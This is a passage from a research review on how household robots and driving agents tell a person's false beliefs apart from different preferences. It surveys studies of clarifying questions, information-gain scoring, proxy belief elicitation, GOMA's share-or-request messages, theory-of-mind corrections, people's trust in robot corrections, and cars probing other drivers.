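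*Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) gives software agents a stricter rule. The agent should look up or verify missing facts, such as an order number or a store's policy, and ask the user only about genuine preferences, such as a colour or a shipping speed. This spares the user questions that a database could answer. But whether the driver knows about the short road fits neither category, because it is a fact about the driver that a traffic database does not contain.

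### Questions that people can answer

Even a question on the right subject is useless if the person can't answer it. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) study robots that learn how a person wants them to move. The robot shows two movements and asks which is better. If it is learning how fast to reach for a plate and considers every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely, the question that splits the possibilities most evenly compares 4.9 with 5.1 metres per second. Hardly anyone could tell these apart, so the answer would be nearly random.

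A popular method called volume removal chooses questions to rule out as many wrong hypotheses as possible. But its score rewards any question whose answer is hard to predict, even if the person is merely guessing, so it tends to produce uninformative questions. Bıyık and colleagues prove that asking someone to choose between two identical movements gets the highest possible score. The method works in practice only because its search often settles on a different question.

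Their alternative is information gain, which they rewrite as the difference between two kinds of uncertainty:

information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | what the person wants)

H is entropy, the measure of uncertainty used earlier. The first term measures how unsure the robot is about what the person will say. The second measures how unsure it would still be if it already knew what the person wanted, which is high when the person finds the options hard to tell apart. A good question has a high first term and a low second one, so the robot can't predict the answer but the person can give it easily.

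The same formula works for Ana if we replace "what the person wants" with the explanation of her walk. The three questions have the following scores, based on the percentages from the first table.

| Question | Robot's uncertainty about the answer | Uncertainty left once the explanation is known | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you want what is in the cupboard?" | 0.40 bits | 0.40 bits | 0.01 bits |
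| "Did you know the mugs were moved?" | 1.00 bits | 0.55 bits | 0.45 bits |
| "What are you looking for?" | 0.98 bits | 0.29 bits | 0.69 bits |

The order is the same as when ranking by value. The cupboard question is easy for Ana to answer, but she almost always says yes, so the robot could have predicted her answer. The formula accounts for this only if the robot's model allows for a mistaken belief. If the robot assumes that Ana knows what is in the cupboard, it will give the question a high score.

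Bıyık and colleagues compared the two methods with 15 people in two simulations, one of driving and one of a robot that throws objects into baskets, and with 12 people and a real robot arm. Each participant in an experiment answered 30 questions, half from each method, in random order. In all three settings, people rated the information-gain questions as easier. In the two simulations, they also preferred the behaviour that the robot had learned from those questions. (The researchers did not run this last comparison on the real arm.)

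These studies are small, but they support the claim that a robot can both make its questions easier to answer and learn more from them. The participants could see both options in full, however, so the experiments don't show how people answer when they are wrong about the facts. The method also depends on the robot's model of how people choose, as Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge.

In their simulations, users gave fewer wrong answers when they could also reply "About Equal". Ana could also say that either will do. An and colleagues argue that some people have no fixed preference between two options, and that in that case an assistant should stop trying to find one. If Ana often takes whatever is nearest, asking her every morning will not uncover a rule behind her choices.

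### Answers that point the wrong way

People can also give clear but wrong answers. Asked a knowledge question, an uninformed person may say "yes, I knew" because it is easy to say and admitting ignorance may be embarrassing. Suppose again that everyone who wants a glass knows about the mugs, and let f be the share of uninformed people who claim to have known. The question is then worth 1.9 − 6f, leaving aside the effect of informing Ana. This is 0.7 when f is 20%, as in the table, and only 0.1 when f is 30%. Above about 32%, the robot should ignore the answer.

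Leading questions produce another error, since some people agree with whatever the question suggests. Suppose 98% of people agree when the suggestion is right and 30% agree out of politeness when it is wrong. "You're looking for a mug, aren't you?" is then worth 1.3, and "You're looking for a glass, aren't you?" is worth only 0.2, because polite agreement has different consequences in each case. If Ana wants a glass and politely agrees that she wants a mug, the robot fetches a mug, as it would have done without asking. If she wants a mug and politely agrees that she wants a glass, the robot doesn't fetch the mug, which would have helped her. A robot that can't avoid a leading question should therefore suggest the item it would fetch anyway, though the neutral question is still better, at 1.6.

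"Why" questions carry a different risk, which is that the person may give a false reason. If the assistant asks the driver why he took the long road, he may say "the other one's closed", which shows that he acted on a belief about the other road. But if he took it out of habit, he may make up a reason, such as liking the view. The assistant would then record a preference he doesn't have and might choose scenic routes for him in future. A person may also not want to admit giving in to temptation, the third explanation in the earlier donut-shop experiments. If the assistant offers the driver the short road instead, it can learn what he chooses without asking him for a reason.

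### Measuring a belief through a proxy

Economists face a related problem when they measure what people believe. They often pay people for accurate predictions, but someone who cares about the outcome may be better off reporting a false belief. In *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, Tsakas (2022) gives the example of a woman whose husband is paralysed by a neurological illness. She thinks he has a 10% chance of recovering within a year. Money would be worth much more to her if he recovered, because they could spend it together.

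Suppose an economist asks the wife for the probability, r, that her husband will recover, and pays her 100 × (1 − (1 − r)²) if he does and 100 × (1 − r²) if he doesn't. Someone who values money equally in both cases earns the most, on average, by reporting their true belief. But if an extra dollar is worth 81 times as much to her when he recovers, her best report is 90%, because it makes the payment larger in the case where she values money more. An economist who ignored this would conclude that she was very optimistic.

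Other payment schemes have the same difficulty. Her choices depend on the probability she assigns to each outcome multiplied by what money is worth to her in that outcome. She would make exactly the same choices if she thought recovery was more likely and valued money after recovery less by the same factor, with a matching change for the other outcome. As with Ana's walk, the economist can observe only the combined effect of the belief and the preference.

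Tsakas solves the problem by asking about a proxy, a second event that is related to the first but that the person has no separate reason to care about. Suppose the husband enters a drug trial in which he has a 50% chance of getting the drug and otherwise gets a placebo. His wife knows these odds but not which he receives. The economist asks her, "If he recovers, how likely is it that he had the placebo? And if he stays paralysed?" Once she takes the outcome as given, she doesn't care which treatment he had, so she has no reason to distort her answers.

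Say she answers 12.5% and 75%. Let x be the overall probability of recovery that she assigns with the trial under way. Her two answers must average out to the known 50% chance of a placebo:

0.125x + 0.75(1 − x) = 0.5

This gives x = 0.4, so the probability that he has the placebo and recovers is 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.05. Dividing by the 0.5 chance of a placebo gives a 10% chance of recovery with the placebo. Since a placebo doesn't change his prospects, she also put his chance of recovery at 10% before anyone mentioned the trial.

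The method needs a proxy whose probabilities everyone knows, with at least one result, such as the placebo, that leaves the original belief unchanged. The proxy must be related to the outcome, or we could learn nothing about the outcome from her answers. If there are more than two possible outcomes, the proxy must have at least as many results as there are outcomes, and each outcome must imply a different pattern of results.

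A drug trial is seldom available, so Tsakas suggests easier proxies. The economist could tell the wife that a doctor predicts a recovery but has a 50% chance of being a charlatan whose predictions are worthless. She would then judge how likely the doctor is to be a charlatan if the patient recovers, and how likely if the patient doesn't. For beliefs about an average in a population, such as how many patients a drug will cure, a known characteristic like age can serve as the proxy.

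The result is a theorem whose basic form assumes that people update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. It also requires the person to give two hypothetical probabilities, which is far too much to ask of someone looking for a mug. And it deals with people who have a stake in what is true, whereas if Ana made a false claim, it would be because her answer embarrassed her. But a household robot can still use the idea of asking about something related that the person has no reason to distort.

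For instance, the robot could ask "Where are the mugs?" If Ana doesn't know about the move, she will say "in the cupboard", and she can't easily claim to have known. If she says what she actually believes 95% of the time, this question is worth 0.7 even when half of the people who want a glass are uninformed. "Did you know the mugs were moved?" was worth nothing in that case. However, asking where the mugs are makes her think the robot doesn't know.

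### What a question gives away

People infer what a robot hasn't learned from the questions it asks. In *Here's What I've Learned*, Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021) give the example of a robot that has learned where to stack dishes but not how high to carry them. Its most informative question might compare a low movement that ends with the dishes stacked and a high one that doesn't. The robot learns which height the person prefers from their choice, but the person is likely to conclude that the robot is also still unsure about stacking.

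In Habibian and colleagues' model of this inference, the person assumes that the robot is unsure about whatever differs between the options and sure about whatever stays the same. In an online study, 50 people watched sets of three questions that the robot had chosen to make its knowledge clear. From the questions alone, they correctly judged which of three features the robot understood. A follow-up with another 50 people found no significant difference between questions that varied several features at once and questions that varied one at a time.

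A question chosen only to show what the robot has learned may give it no new information. The researchers therefore had the robot score each question on information gain plus a weighted term for how accurately the person would understand what it had learned. Ten people taught three tasks to this robot and to one that used information gain alone, answering eight questions per task. The participants rated the behaviour the two robots learned about equally, but found the questions from the combined method easier, more revealing and better focused.

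In a second study with ten new participants, the researchers secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up. After twelve questions chosen by information gain alone, people were unsure what the robot had learned about any of the three features. With the combined method, they recognized that it had learned the other two features but not the cup. The samples are small and the tasks simple, but the result suggests that people can spot a gap in a robot's knowledge from its questions, which would let them correct it.

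For Ana, "Do you want the red mug or the blue one?" implies that the robot is sure she wants a mug. If she wants a glass, she may correct the assumption or just pick a colour. "What are you looking for?" implies only that the robot doesn't know what she wants, which is true.

A clarifying question can also imply that the asker is willing to act on the answer, because people normally ask only when the answer matters to what they will do next. *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (Jackson and Williams, 2020) examines robots that ask for clarification before checking whether an order is acceptable. If someone tells a robot to punch "the student" and it asks "Do you mean Alice or Bob?", it appears willing to punch one of them. Even if it then refuses to punch Alice, it can still seem willing to punch Bob.

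Jackson and Williams tested this with two videos and analysed the responses of 80 people. In both videos, a man alone in an office tells a robot to steal the cash box. In one, the robot asks whether he means the green box or the red one. In the other, it replies that it can't steal either box because stealing is forbidden. People who saw the robot ask the question thought it more likely that the robot considered the theft permissible. The data were about 13,000 times as likely if this predicted difference existed as if it did not. These people also judged the theft more permissible themselves, but the evidence for that predicted difference was weaker, with a ratio of about 19.

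We can't tell from the comparison how much of this came from the question, because the second robot also stated a rule against stealing. Jackson and Williams acknowledge that this may have strengthened people's disapproval. But in earlier studies they summarize, people found immoral actions more permissible after a clarification dialogue than before it. Together, the results suggest that a question can change the views of the people who hear it, at least for a short time and in staged scenes.

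In their remedy, the robot simulates every reading of an order before speaking, discards those that are forbidden or impossible, and asks only about the rest. If only one reading is left, it states its assumption and acts. If none is left, it explains why. This could also help with mistaken beliefs. If Ana asks for "the mug in the cupboard" and there is no mug there, the robot would discover this and tell her, which is more useful than asking which mug she means.

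### No direct comparison so far

Nobody appears to have directly tested whether a knowledge question or a preference question works better after a person does something unexpected. *MindHelper* (2026) comes close, since it tests robots on both false beliefs about where things are and goals that people haven't stated. But in its example, a robot sees David looking for an apple in the wrong place, decides whether to step in or stay silent, and brings him the apple from the refrigerator without asking him anything.

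The percentages for Ana's answers are therefore guesses, and the ranking of the questions depends on them. Two rates matter most for the knowledge question: how often uninformed people claim to have known, and how often people who want something else are also uninformed. Researchers could measure the first by controlling what participants know and want, letting them act, and then asking each one of them one of the questions. The second varies between households, so a robot would have to estimate it from what it has seen people notice.

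## Experiments with robots that ask, inform or correct

Besides asking her, a robot that suspects Ana is mistaken can tell her where the mugs are, put them back in the cupboard before she gets there, or keep quiet and let her find out. Researchers have tried all three alternatives in simulation and some with people, and most of their robots never ask a question. The robots detect false beliefs fairly well in simple settings, but it is much less certain whether people believe a robot that corrects them.

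### Sharing a fact, requesting one or saying nothing

Ying, Jha and colleagues (2024), in *GOMA*, describe a method that can both tell and ask. The name is short for Goal-Oriented Mental Alignment. A person and a robot work in the same home, each sees only part of it, and at every time step the robot does the following:

1. It updates its own picture of the home from what it sees and what the person says. It counts a fact as known if its entropy about that fact is below a set limit.
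2. It updates the probability of each possible goal, according to how well that goal explains the person's latest action and message. A language model helps with this step.
3. It keeps a set of samples, each of which is a guess at what the person believes. For each sample it draws a possible goal and a possible state of the home, works out what the person would have seen, and adjusts the guess.
4. A planner computes what the person would do next under each sample, and what they would do if they also knew one more fact that the robot knows. It then does the same for the robot, adding one fact that the person may know.
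5. The robot scores each possible message by how much it would change a plan, and sends the best one unless silence scores higher.

The scores are

R(share s) = KL( average of π_H(a | b_H + s, g) ‖ average of π_H(a | b_H, g) ) − C

R(request s) = KL( π_R(a | b_R + s, g) ‖ π_R(a | b_R, g) ) − C

R(say nothing) = 0

Here π is a plan, meaning the probability of each next action a, for the person (H) or the robot (R). It depends on beliefs b and a goal g, and "+ s" means that the other party's view of fact s replaces the planner's own. The averages run over the samples, and C is the cost of a message. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities P is from another set Q:

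KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) × ln [ P(a) / Q(a) ]

It is 0 when the two plans are the same. So the robot shares a fact if knowing it would change what the person does, and asks for a fact if knowing it would change what the robot does.

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that Ana wants a mug and believes the mugs are in the cupboard, and a 40% chance that she wants a glass. It also assumes that people go to the place that looks best to them 95% of the time, and otherwise go to the other. Without a message, the robot predicts a 95% chance that she will go to the cupboard. If it told her about the dishwasher, it would predict a 59% chance that she would go there. The divergence between the two predictions is 1.1, so the robot speaks if C is lower than that. If it thought there was only a 10% chance that she wanted a mug, the divergence would be 0.06, and it would speak only if C were lower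 than that.

Unlike information gain, this score doesn't count facts that wouldn't change anyone's plan. But it measures how much a plan changes, not how much better the result is. A message that saves Ana two steps can score as high as one that saves her a trip to the shops. Ying and colleagues call the score a proxy, because the effect of a message on the whole task is hard to estimate. The score also depends on how much random error the planner allows for. If the planner assumed that people go to the wrong place 1% of the time instead of 5%, the message about the dishwasher would score 2.1, although it would be about as useful to Ana.

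### What GOMA can ask about

GOMA's requests are questions about the world, such as where the forks are or how far the other player has got with a dish. Its messages can only cover facts that the robot or the person may know, so the robot can't ask "What are you looking for?" or ask why the person went to a particular cupboard. It has to infer what the person wants from their actions and from anything they say. In the example above, it would tell Ana where the mugs are based on its 60% estimate, and it couldn't ask about the other 40%.

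Requests are also a problem when the person is mistaken, because GOMA defines knowledge as confidence. If Ana is certain that the mugs are in the cupboard, she counts as knowing where they are. Adopting her belief would change the robot's plan for fetching one, so the formula as written gives a high score to asking her where they are, even if the robot has just seen them in the dishwasher. A designer would have to rule out such requests or make the robot check the person's answers against what it has seen.

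### GOMA with simulated and real partners

Ying and colleagues first tested GOMA in a version of Overcooked, a cooking game, with a simulated person as the partner. The two players were in separate rooms, so neither could see the other's progress. Cooked food cooled while it waited, so they had to coordinate their timing. Over four recipes, each run ten times, the team with GOMA needed 47 steps on average, a speed-up of 45% over one player working alone.

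The researchers also added up the steps, the messages and a penalty for cold food, so a lower total was better. GOMA's total was 58, compared with 65 for an assistant that never spoke. A third assistant followed a fixed rule of announcing every finished sub-task and regularly asking about its partner's progress. It did worse than the silent one, with a total of 72.

The second test used VirtualHome, a household simulator, with tasks such as setting a table or loading a dishwasher. The simulated person started by asking for help with part of the task. In one run, the robot inferred from the request that the person needed two plates and two forks. When it then saw the person open the fridge, it told them that the plates were on the coffee table. This is much like telling Ana about the dishwasher, except that the person had already said something about the goal.

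Across 25 scenarios, GOMA took 20 steps on average and was 56% faster than the person alone. An assistant that mentioned objects at random sent 5.4 messages per run and did only slightly better than a silent one. CoELA, a language-model agent, sent 3.0 messages per run, but they were about its own search. When asked to help find a fork, it would later report finding one, but it did not mention things it had seen that the person needed.

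Twelve people then did similar tasks through an online interface, each working once with every assistant and once alone. GOMA was again the fastest, and participants rated it highest on all four questions. The assistant that talked at random was no better than a silent one this time, because people stopped paying attention to it. GOMA and CoELA inferred goals by the same method, but participants rated only GOMA as understanding what they wanted. Ying and colleagues attribute this to GOMA's messages, which were about things the person needed.

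These results support telling people relevant facts, at least in a simulator where every assistant has the full list of possible goals. The benefit of GOMA's questions is unknown because no version could share facts but not request them. The study with people is also small, with three trials for each of its 20 scenarios.

### Finding the belief that a plan depends on

Shvo, Klassen and McIlraith, in *Explaining the Plans of Agents via Theory of Mind*, approach the problem through logic instead of probability. Their assistant looks for a plan that it thinks will fail but that the person thinks will work:

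B_R ¬valid(π, G) and B_R B_H valid(π, G)

B_R means "the robot believes", B_H means "the person believes", and valid(π, G) means that plan π achieves goal G. The robot works backwards from the goal to find the conditions that the plan depends on. Ana's plan to get a mug from the cupboard works only if the mugs are there. She believes they are and the robot believes they aren't, so the robot searches for a statement that would make her view of the plan match its own. If she were also wrong about the teaspoons, the robot wouldn't mention them, because her plan doesn't involve them.

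The researchers tried the method on 36 people recruited online, who imagined being medics in need of a medical kit. The researchers told them the wrong location for the supply tent and asked which of four places they would go to. Nobody chose the right one. After a virtual assistant stated the true location, 97% chose correctly.

This shows that people can use such a statement, but the test was easy. The participants had only been told the first location and had no reason to prefer it to the second. Everyone's goal was fixed in advance, so the assistant never had to consider a different preference. The method assumes that the person believes what the assistant says, and Shvo and colleagues leave trust for future work.

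In a second scenario, participants had to predict where a teammate would go, and wrongly believed that the teammate had heard about the tent's new location. Again, nobody answered correctly at first. After the assistant explained what the teammate didn't know, either 72% or 80% did (the paper gives both figures). Reasoning about someone else's false belief seems to be harder than correcting one's own.

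Shvo, Hari and colleagues (2022), in *Proactive Robotic Assistance via Theory of Mind*, extended the approach to Pepper, a humanoid robot, and had it infer the person's goal as well. In their example, Alice puts a bowl in one cabinet and leaves the kitchen, and Bob moves the bowl to another. Alice comes back and picks up a can of soup. The robot has a list of possible goals and chooses the one that makes her actions look least wasteful. Picking up soup is a wasted step if she wants coffee, so the robot concludes that she is making soup and will look for the bowl in the wrong cabinet.

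The can of soup settles the preference before the belief matters. Ana's walk provides no such clue.

The robot can then tell Alice where the bowl is or move it back. The researchers found that aiming only to remove the disagreement was wrong, because the robot could do so by telling her that the bowl had left the first cabinet and then hiding it somewhere else. Alice and the robot would then agree that both of her possible plans would fail, and she would have no bowl. The researchers therefore also required that at least one plan work and that Alice believe it works.

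Their system produces the sentence "If you're looking for Bowl1, it's in Cabinet2, not in Cabinet1". The "if" clause makes the sentence useful when the robot is unsure about the person's goal. Suppose the robot tells Ana, "If you're looking for a mug, they're in the dishwasher". If she wants a glass, she can ignore this, and the robot hasn't misled her about what it thinks she wants. Putting the mugs back in the cupboard would also work whether she wants a mug or a glass, if the robot could do it before she arrived.

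Speed is a practical limit. The robot took no more than a few seconds to find a suitable intervention in simple home scenes, but up to five minutes in some larger planning problems. A delay that long would be too late to help Ana find the glasses.

### When a correction isn't worth making

A robot that corrects every relevant mistake will sometimes interrupt for no benefit. In *Theory of Mind based Communication for Human Agent Cooperation*, Buehler and Weisswange (2020) give their robot the same reward as the person, minus a penalty for each message. The robot infers the person's beliefs from their actions and simulates what the person would do with and without each possible message. It speaks only if the improvement is greater than the penalty. This is closer to the value of information than GOMA's score, because it measures improvements in results rather than changes of plan. However,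 the robot can only inform the person and cannot ask questions.

The examples take place on a small grid, where each move carries a penalty of 1 for the person and each message carries a penalty of 1.5. In the first, a simulated woman is heading for a goal and wrongly thinks that a door on the short route is open. The robot doesn't know at first whether she is wrong about the door or about where the goal is. She turns right twice, and the second turn makes sense only if she expects to get through the door. The robot then tells her that the door is closed. With only a general warning, she would have known that something was wrong but not which belief to change.

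In the second example, Ana is also wrong about the door but is about to see it for herself. The robot stays silent because a wasted step is less trouble for her than a message. Many false beliefs in a kitchen are like this. If Ana's hand is already on the cupboard door, telling her about the mugs saves her almost nothing.

In the third, she is wrong about where the goal is and doesn't know whether the door is open. If the robot immediately told her where the goal is, she would go to check the door first, which is worse than letting her carry on. The statement would be true and relevant, but it would fill only one of the two gaps in her knowledge. Buehler and Weisswange note that a robot could in theory do better with a false statement, but that this could damage trust.

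They chose these cases to illustrate the method, and no people took part. In all three, the robot already knew what the woman was trying to do and had to find out what she believed. It had to tell apart two or three possible false beliefs, but never had to consider whether she had a different preference instead.

### Telling people, then asking what they want

Angelopoulos, Hellou and colleagues (2025), in *Robot, Did You Read My Mind?*, compared informing people with informing them and then asking. In their online study, 110 people worked with a simulated robot that had to tidy away a teddy bear and a ball. Participants saw where the toys were and told the robot which side to start on. Fog then hid the room, and the toys changed places. Each person saw one of four robots:

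| Robot | What it did on reaching the first toy |
|---|---|
| Informs and asks | said that someone had moved the toys, and asked whether to pick this one up or go to the other place |
| Informs | said that someone had swapped the toys, and picked this one up |
| Obeys | said it was picking up the toy the person had suggested |
| Ignores | went to the other side from the one chosen, and said it was picking up the object |

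The first robot stated the fact and then asked a preference question, like the navigation assistant in the short-road example. Participants rated the two robots that mentioned the swap as more transparent (clearer, more predictable and closer to what they expected) than the two that didn't, and as more helpful for understanding what had changed.

Angelopoulos and colleagues found no significant difference on any of these ratings between the robot that only informed people and the one that also asked a question. People rated the robot that asked as more competent than the robots that obeyed or ignored them, whereas the robot that only informed showed no such advantage. That is weak evidence that asking improved the ratings, because the direct comparison between the two informing robots was not significant. With fewer than 30 people per robot on average, the study could easily have missed a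 modest effect. The ratings also don't show whether the question helped the robot pick up the right toy.

The answers to the question still left one ambiguity. The researchers ran their model on an example in which the person wants the ball, hears about the swap, and tells the robot to pick up the teddy bear anyway. The model inferred that the person still wanted the ball and had not taken in the correction. This was right because the researchers had set up the example that way, but a real person might give the same answer because they don't mind which toy goes first. To find out, the robot would have to ask whether the order matters.

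### People who don't believe the robot

In *Can You Handle The Truth?* (Hellou, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2025), a physical Pepper robot corrected people face to face. Each of 98 participants drew a slip showing an order for three coloured balls, then watched the experimenter put the balls in three boxes. While the participant filled in a questionnaire outside the room, the experimenter swapped two of the balls. The participant then asked the robot for the balls one at a time. When someone in a group of 50 insisted on the wrong box, the robot explained that a ball had moved. With the other 48 participants, it went along with the mistake.

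Only 8 of the 50 accepted the correction. There was no significant difference in trust, warmth or competence between the two groups, although the researchers had expected the correcting robot to earn more trust. People were also no more likely to say that the correcting robot had taken their initial belief into account.

The participants' comments partly explain this. Some were "surprised and suspicious" when the robot contradicted them. Others trusted the experimenter more than the robot, and several wanted a fuller account of what had happened. Participants had seen the balls go into the boxes and didn't know that anyone had touched them since, so their doubts about the robot were reasonable. Those who accepted the correction often said that they trusted technology in general.

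The lack of a difference in trust has more than one possible cause. People who refused the correction ended with the wrong final order, as did people whose robot went along with them, so 90 of the 98 people failed the task, including most of those whose robot had tried to help. With about 50 people per group, the comparison could also reliably detect only a difference of more than half a standard deviation. The result therefore doesn't show that correction has no effect on trust, but it does undermine the idea that people will value a robot more simply for trying to help.

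The 8 people who accepted the correction scored the robot 1.7 points higher for moral trust than the 42 who refused. But they may have trusted it more from the start, or scored it higher because their task succeeded. In an online maze study, *Exploring Theory of Mind for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Romeo, McKenna and colleagues found that a robot imitating theory of mind (reasoning about what others believe and want) affected people's trust and decisions. Hellou and colleagues point out that a hidden person controlled this robot, a technique called "Wizard of Oz".

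The two studies of corrections suggest that people like being told what has changed when they have little reason to doubt it, and resist when the robot contradicts something they saw. The medics in the supply-tent study had only heard the first location, not seen it, and 97% accepted the new one, compared with 16% in Hellou and colleagues' experiment. The studies differ in many other ways, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of seeing something for oneself, but it is a reason not to assume that a true statement will change a person's mind.

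### What a refused correction tells the robot

Telling a person the relevant fact can distinguish a mistaken belief from a different preference if an uninformed person changes course on hearing it and someone with a different preference does not. In Hellou and colleagues' experiment, the slip of paper determined what everyone was looking for, so all 42 people who stuck to the wrong box did so because of a false belief. A robot that attributed their persistence to a different preference would have been wrong in every case.

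Suppose the same proportion applied to Ana, and that she always continues to the cupboard if she wants a glass. The robot starts with a 60% probability that she wants a mug and tells her about the dishwasher. If she keeps going, the probability should fall only to 56%, because 84% of people who wanted a mug would also have kept going. If the robot assumed she believed what it told her, it would instead conclude that she definitely wants a glass. If she turns towards the dishwasher, she almost certainly wants a mug.

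Most of the planners described earlier wrongly assume that the person will believe what the robot says. GOMA updates its samples of the person's beliefs as soon as the robot has shared a fact. The inform action in Shvo, Klassen and McIlraith's method has the same effect. Buehler and Weisswange treat transmission as almost perfectly reliable in their example, although their equations allow for lower reliability. If the person doesn't believe a correction, a robot that uses any of these methods could therefore wrongly record a preference.

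If only 16% of people believed the robot, telling Ana about the dishwasher would be worth 0.8, far less than fetching a mug without asking. Ana is probably more likely to believe it, since people load dishwashers every evening and she has no experimenter to trust instead. The robot could also say how it knows, for example that it saw someone load the mugs last night. One of Hellou and colleagues' participants suggested this kind of explanation, and the researchers propose testing it.

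### Facts the robot lacks and facts the person lacks

When a person and a robot disagree about where something is, the person, the robot, or both may be wrong. The robots in these experiments deal with missing facts in different ways.

| Robot | If the robot lacks a fact | If the person lacks a fact | How it learns the person's goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues (VirtualHome) | asks the person | tells them | from a request for help and their actions |
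| Shvo and colleagues (Pepper) | doesn't ask | tells them or changes the scene | by matching their actions to a list |
| Buehler and Weisswange | sees everything | tells them if it is worth the cost | knows it in advance |
| Angelopoulos and colleagues (informs and asks) | finds out on reaching the toy | tells them | by asking, before and after the discovery |
| Hellou and colleagues (corrects) | knows where the balls are | tells them | from requests for each ball |

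Only the robots in the first and fourth rows ask questions. GOMA asks for a fact it needs, and the toy-tidying robot asks what the person wants done. None of the robots asks what the person believes; they all infer it from what the person has seen or done.

Most of these robots also assume that their own information is right when they correct people. In some of their simulations, Shvo and colleagues gave the robot false beliefs as well, so it could send a person to the wrong room and make the search longer. In the kitchen example, Ana may have emptied the dishwasher before the robot came in. The robot's record of the move would then be out of date, and Ana would be walking to the cupboard because she wants a mug and knows it is there.

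If the robot can look inside the cupboard, it should look before correcting her, since that takes none of her time. If it can't, a question such as "Are the mugs still in the dishwasher?" allows that she may know more than it does. But her answer is useful only if she has seen them. If she hasn't and the robot trusts her answer, it may replace a correct record with a false one.

### What small, scripted tasks can measure

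Controlled tasks have a major advantage over a real kitchen because the experimenter decides what people know and want, which gives a right answer to compare the robot's inference with. Hellou and colleagues could count 42 refusals as mistakes only because they had supplied the goal and swapped the balls themselves. In a home, nobody could be certain whether someone who ignored the robot was mistaken or wanted something else.

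But in a scripted experiment, the researchers may also do some of the robot's work. To film Pepper for their user study, Shvo and colleagues programmed its arm movements in advance, put a phone charger in its hand while the camera was off, and used distorted recordings of their own voices as its speech. Viewers rated it as more helpful than a comparison version and better at recognizing what people were thinking. Those ratings are evidence of how people judge the behaviour on video, but they don't show that Pepper could carry it out or that the same people would welcome it at home.

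The 16% acceptance rate is also specific to its setting. Participants had one short encounter with an unfamiliar robot, after a person they trusted had shown them where everything was. Someone who has lived with a robot for a year will have seen it be right or wrong many times, and could be much more or much less likely to believe its corrections. A designer would need to measure this over time instead of using the laboratory figure.

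The tasks also leave out people with different preferences. The people in the supply-tent and coloured-ball experiments had false beliefs by design, and none had a reason to want the wrong place or box. The same set-up could test both explanations if some participants saw the swap and received a slip that made the unexpected box the right choice. The robot would then have to decide whom to correct, and the experimenters could count how often it corrected someone who already knew about the swap.

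## Robots that test a person by moving

A self-driving car can't ask the driver in the next lane whether he has seen it, but it can edge towards his lane and watch whether he slows down. This is a physical probe, a movement made to see how a person reacts. In *Information Gathering Actions Over Human Internal State*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) planned such movements for a car that doesn't know whether a nearby driver is attentive or distracted. If the car stays in its lane, both kinds of driver keep much the same speed. If it edges over, only the attentive driver brakes.

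### How the car chooses a probe

The car first needs a prediction of how each kind of driver would respond. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, summarizes the approach that she and her co-workers took. The driver treats the car's movement as given and mostly picks the response that suits him best. Write u for the car's movement, r for the driver's response and θ for his hidden state:

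P(r | u, θ) ∝ exp( R(u, r, θ) )

R is how good the outcome is for a driver in state θ. After seeing the response, the car updates its estimate with Bayes' rule, just as the robot did after Ana's walk. But here the car chooses u, so it can look for a movement that the two kinds of driver would respond to differently.

The planner does this by adding expected information gain to the ordinary reward for driving:

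score(u) = expected driving reward + λ × [ H(now) − expected H(after the response) ]

H is the entropy of the car's estimate, and λ sets how much driving reward the car will give up for each bit of information. Suppose the car starts with even odds that the driver is attentive, and that a nudge makes 90% of attentive drivers brake but only 10% of distracted ones. The expected information gain from a nudge is then 0.53 bits. If 10% of attentive drivers and 5% of distracted ones slow down when the car stays in its lane, the expected gain from staying is 0.01 bits.

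Sadigh and colleagues found that probing significantly outperformed passive estimation of drivers' hidden states, both in simulation and in a user study. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) also reports better results from probing than from passive learning, but only in simulation and with drivers whose way of reacting never changes.

The score has the same weakness as information gain, described earlier. If λ is large, the car will nudge drivers even when it does not need to change lanes.

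### Distracted drivers and unwilling ones

Attentive and distracted drivers differ partly in what they know. A distracted driver doesn't know that a car is edging into his lane, so his beliefs explain why he doesn't brake. Ana, however, may be paying full attention and still be wrong about where the mugs are. A nudge tests whether someone has noticed what is happening now, but it reveals little about what they remember or assume.

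Driving style makes the response harder to interpret. *Guided Exploration of Human Intentions for Human-Robot Interaction* (Chen, Hsu and Lee, 2018) studies the same manoeuvre with conservative and aggressive drivers. A conservative driver slows down when the robot car starts to change lanes, while an aggressive one may speed up to keep it out. The aggressive driver knows about the car but prefers to stay ahead of it.

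| Driver | Has seen the car | Likely response to a nudge |
|---|---|---|
| attentive, willing to let it in | yes | brakes |
| attentive, unwilling | yes | keeps his speed or speeds up |
| distracted | no | keeps his speed |

Suppose half of all drivers are distracted, a third are attentive and willing to let the car in, and a sixth are attentive and unwilling. Distracted and unwilling drivers each brake for only 10% of nudges. If a driver doesn't brake, a car that ignores differences in willingness calculates a 90% chance that he is distracted. The correct probabilities are 71% that he is distracted and 24% that he is unwilling. Distracted drivers were three times as common as unwilling ones before the nudge, and the failure to brake doesn't change that ratio. The car could tell the two apart only if the driver sped up to block it, which a driver who hasn't seen the car has no reason to do.

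The confusion is harmless for the lane change, since the car should stay out in both cases. But it matters if the car then sounds its horn, which would help a distracted driver and only annoy an unwilling one. It also matters if the car keeps a record of how people drive. Chen and colleagues' model contains only aggressive and conservative drivers, so it would probably classify a distracted driver who kept his speed as aggressive.

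### Probing where a careful driver would

A probe can also cause the accident it is supposed to help avoid. Participants in Chen and colleagues' study said they felt unsafe when the other car changed lanes very close to them. The researchers therefore reduced the reward for probing in situations where a careful driver would not have made the same move:

bonus = β × p × (expected change in the car's estimate)

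p = (0.05 + n) / (5.05 + n)

β is a constant, like λ, and n is the number of times a careful driver made that move in that situation. A move the driver never made keeps 1% of its bonus, one made 5 times keeps 50%, and one made 20 times keeps 80%.

These counts come from an experiment in which ten licensed drivers used a driving simulator while an experimenter, instructed to be careful, drove the "robot" car. Each participant drove eight times as an aggressive driver and eight times as a conservative one. The researchers also used the 160 recordings to model how each type of driver reacts.

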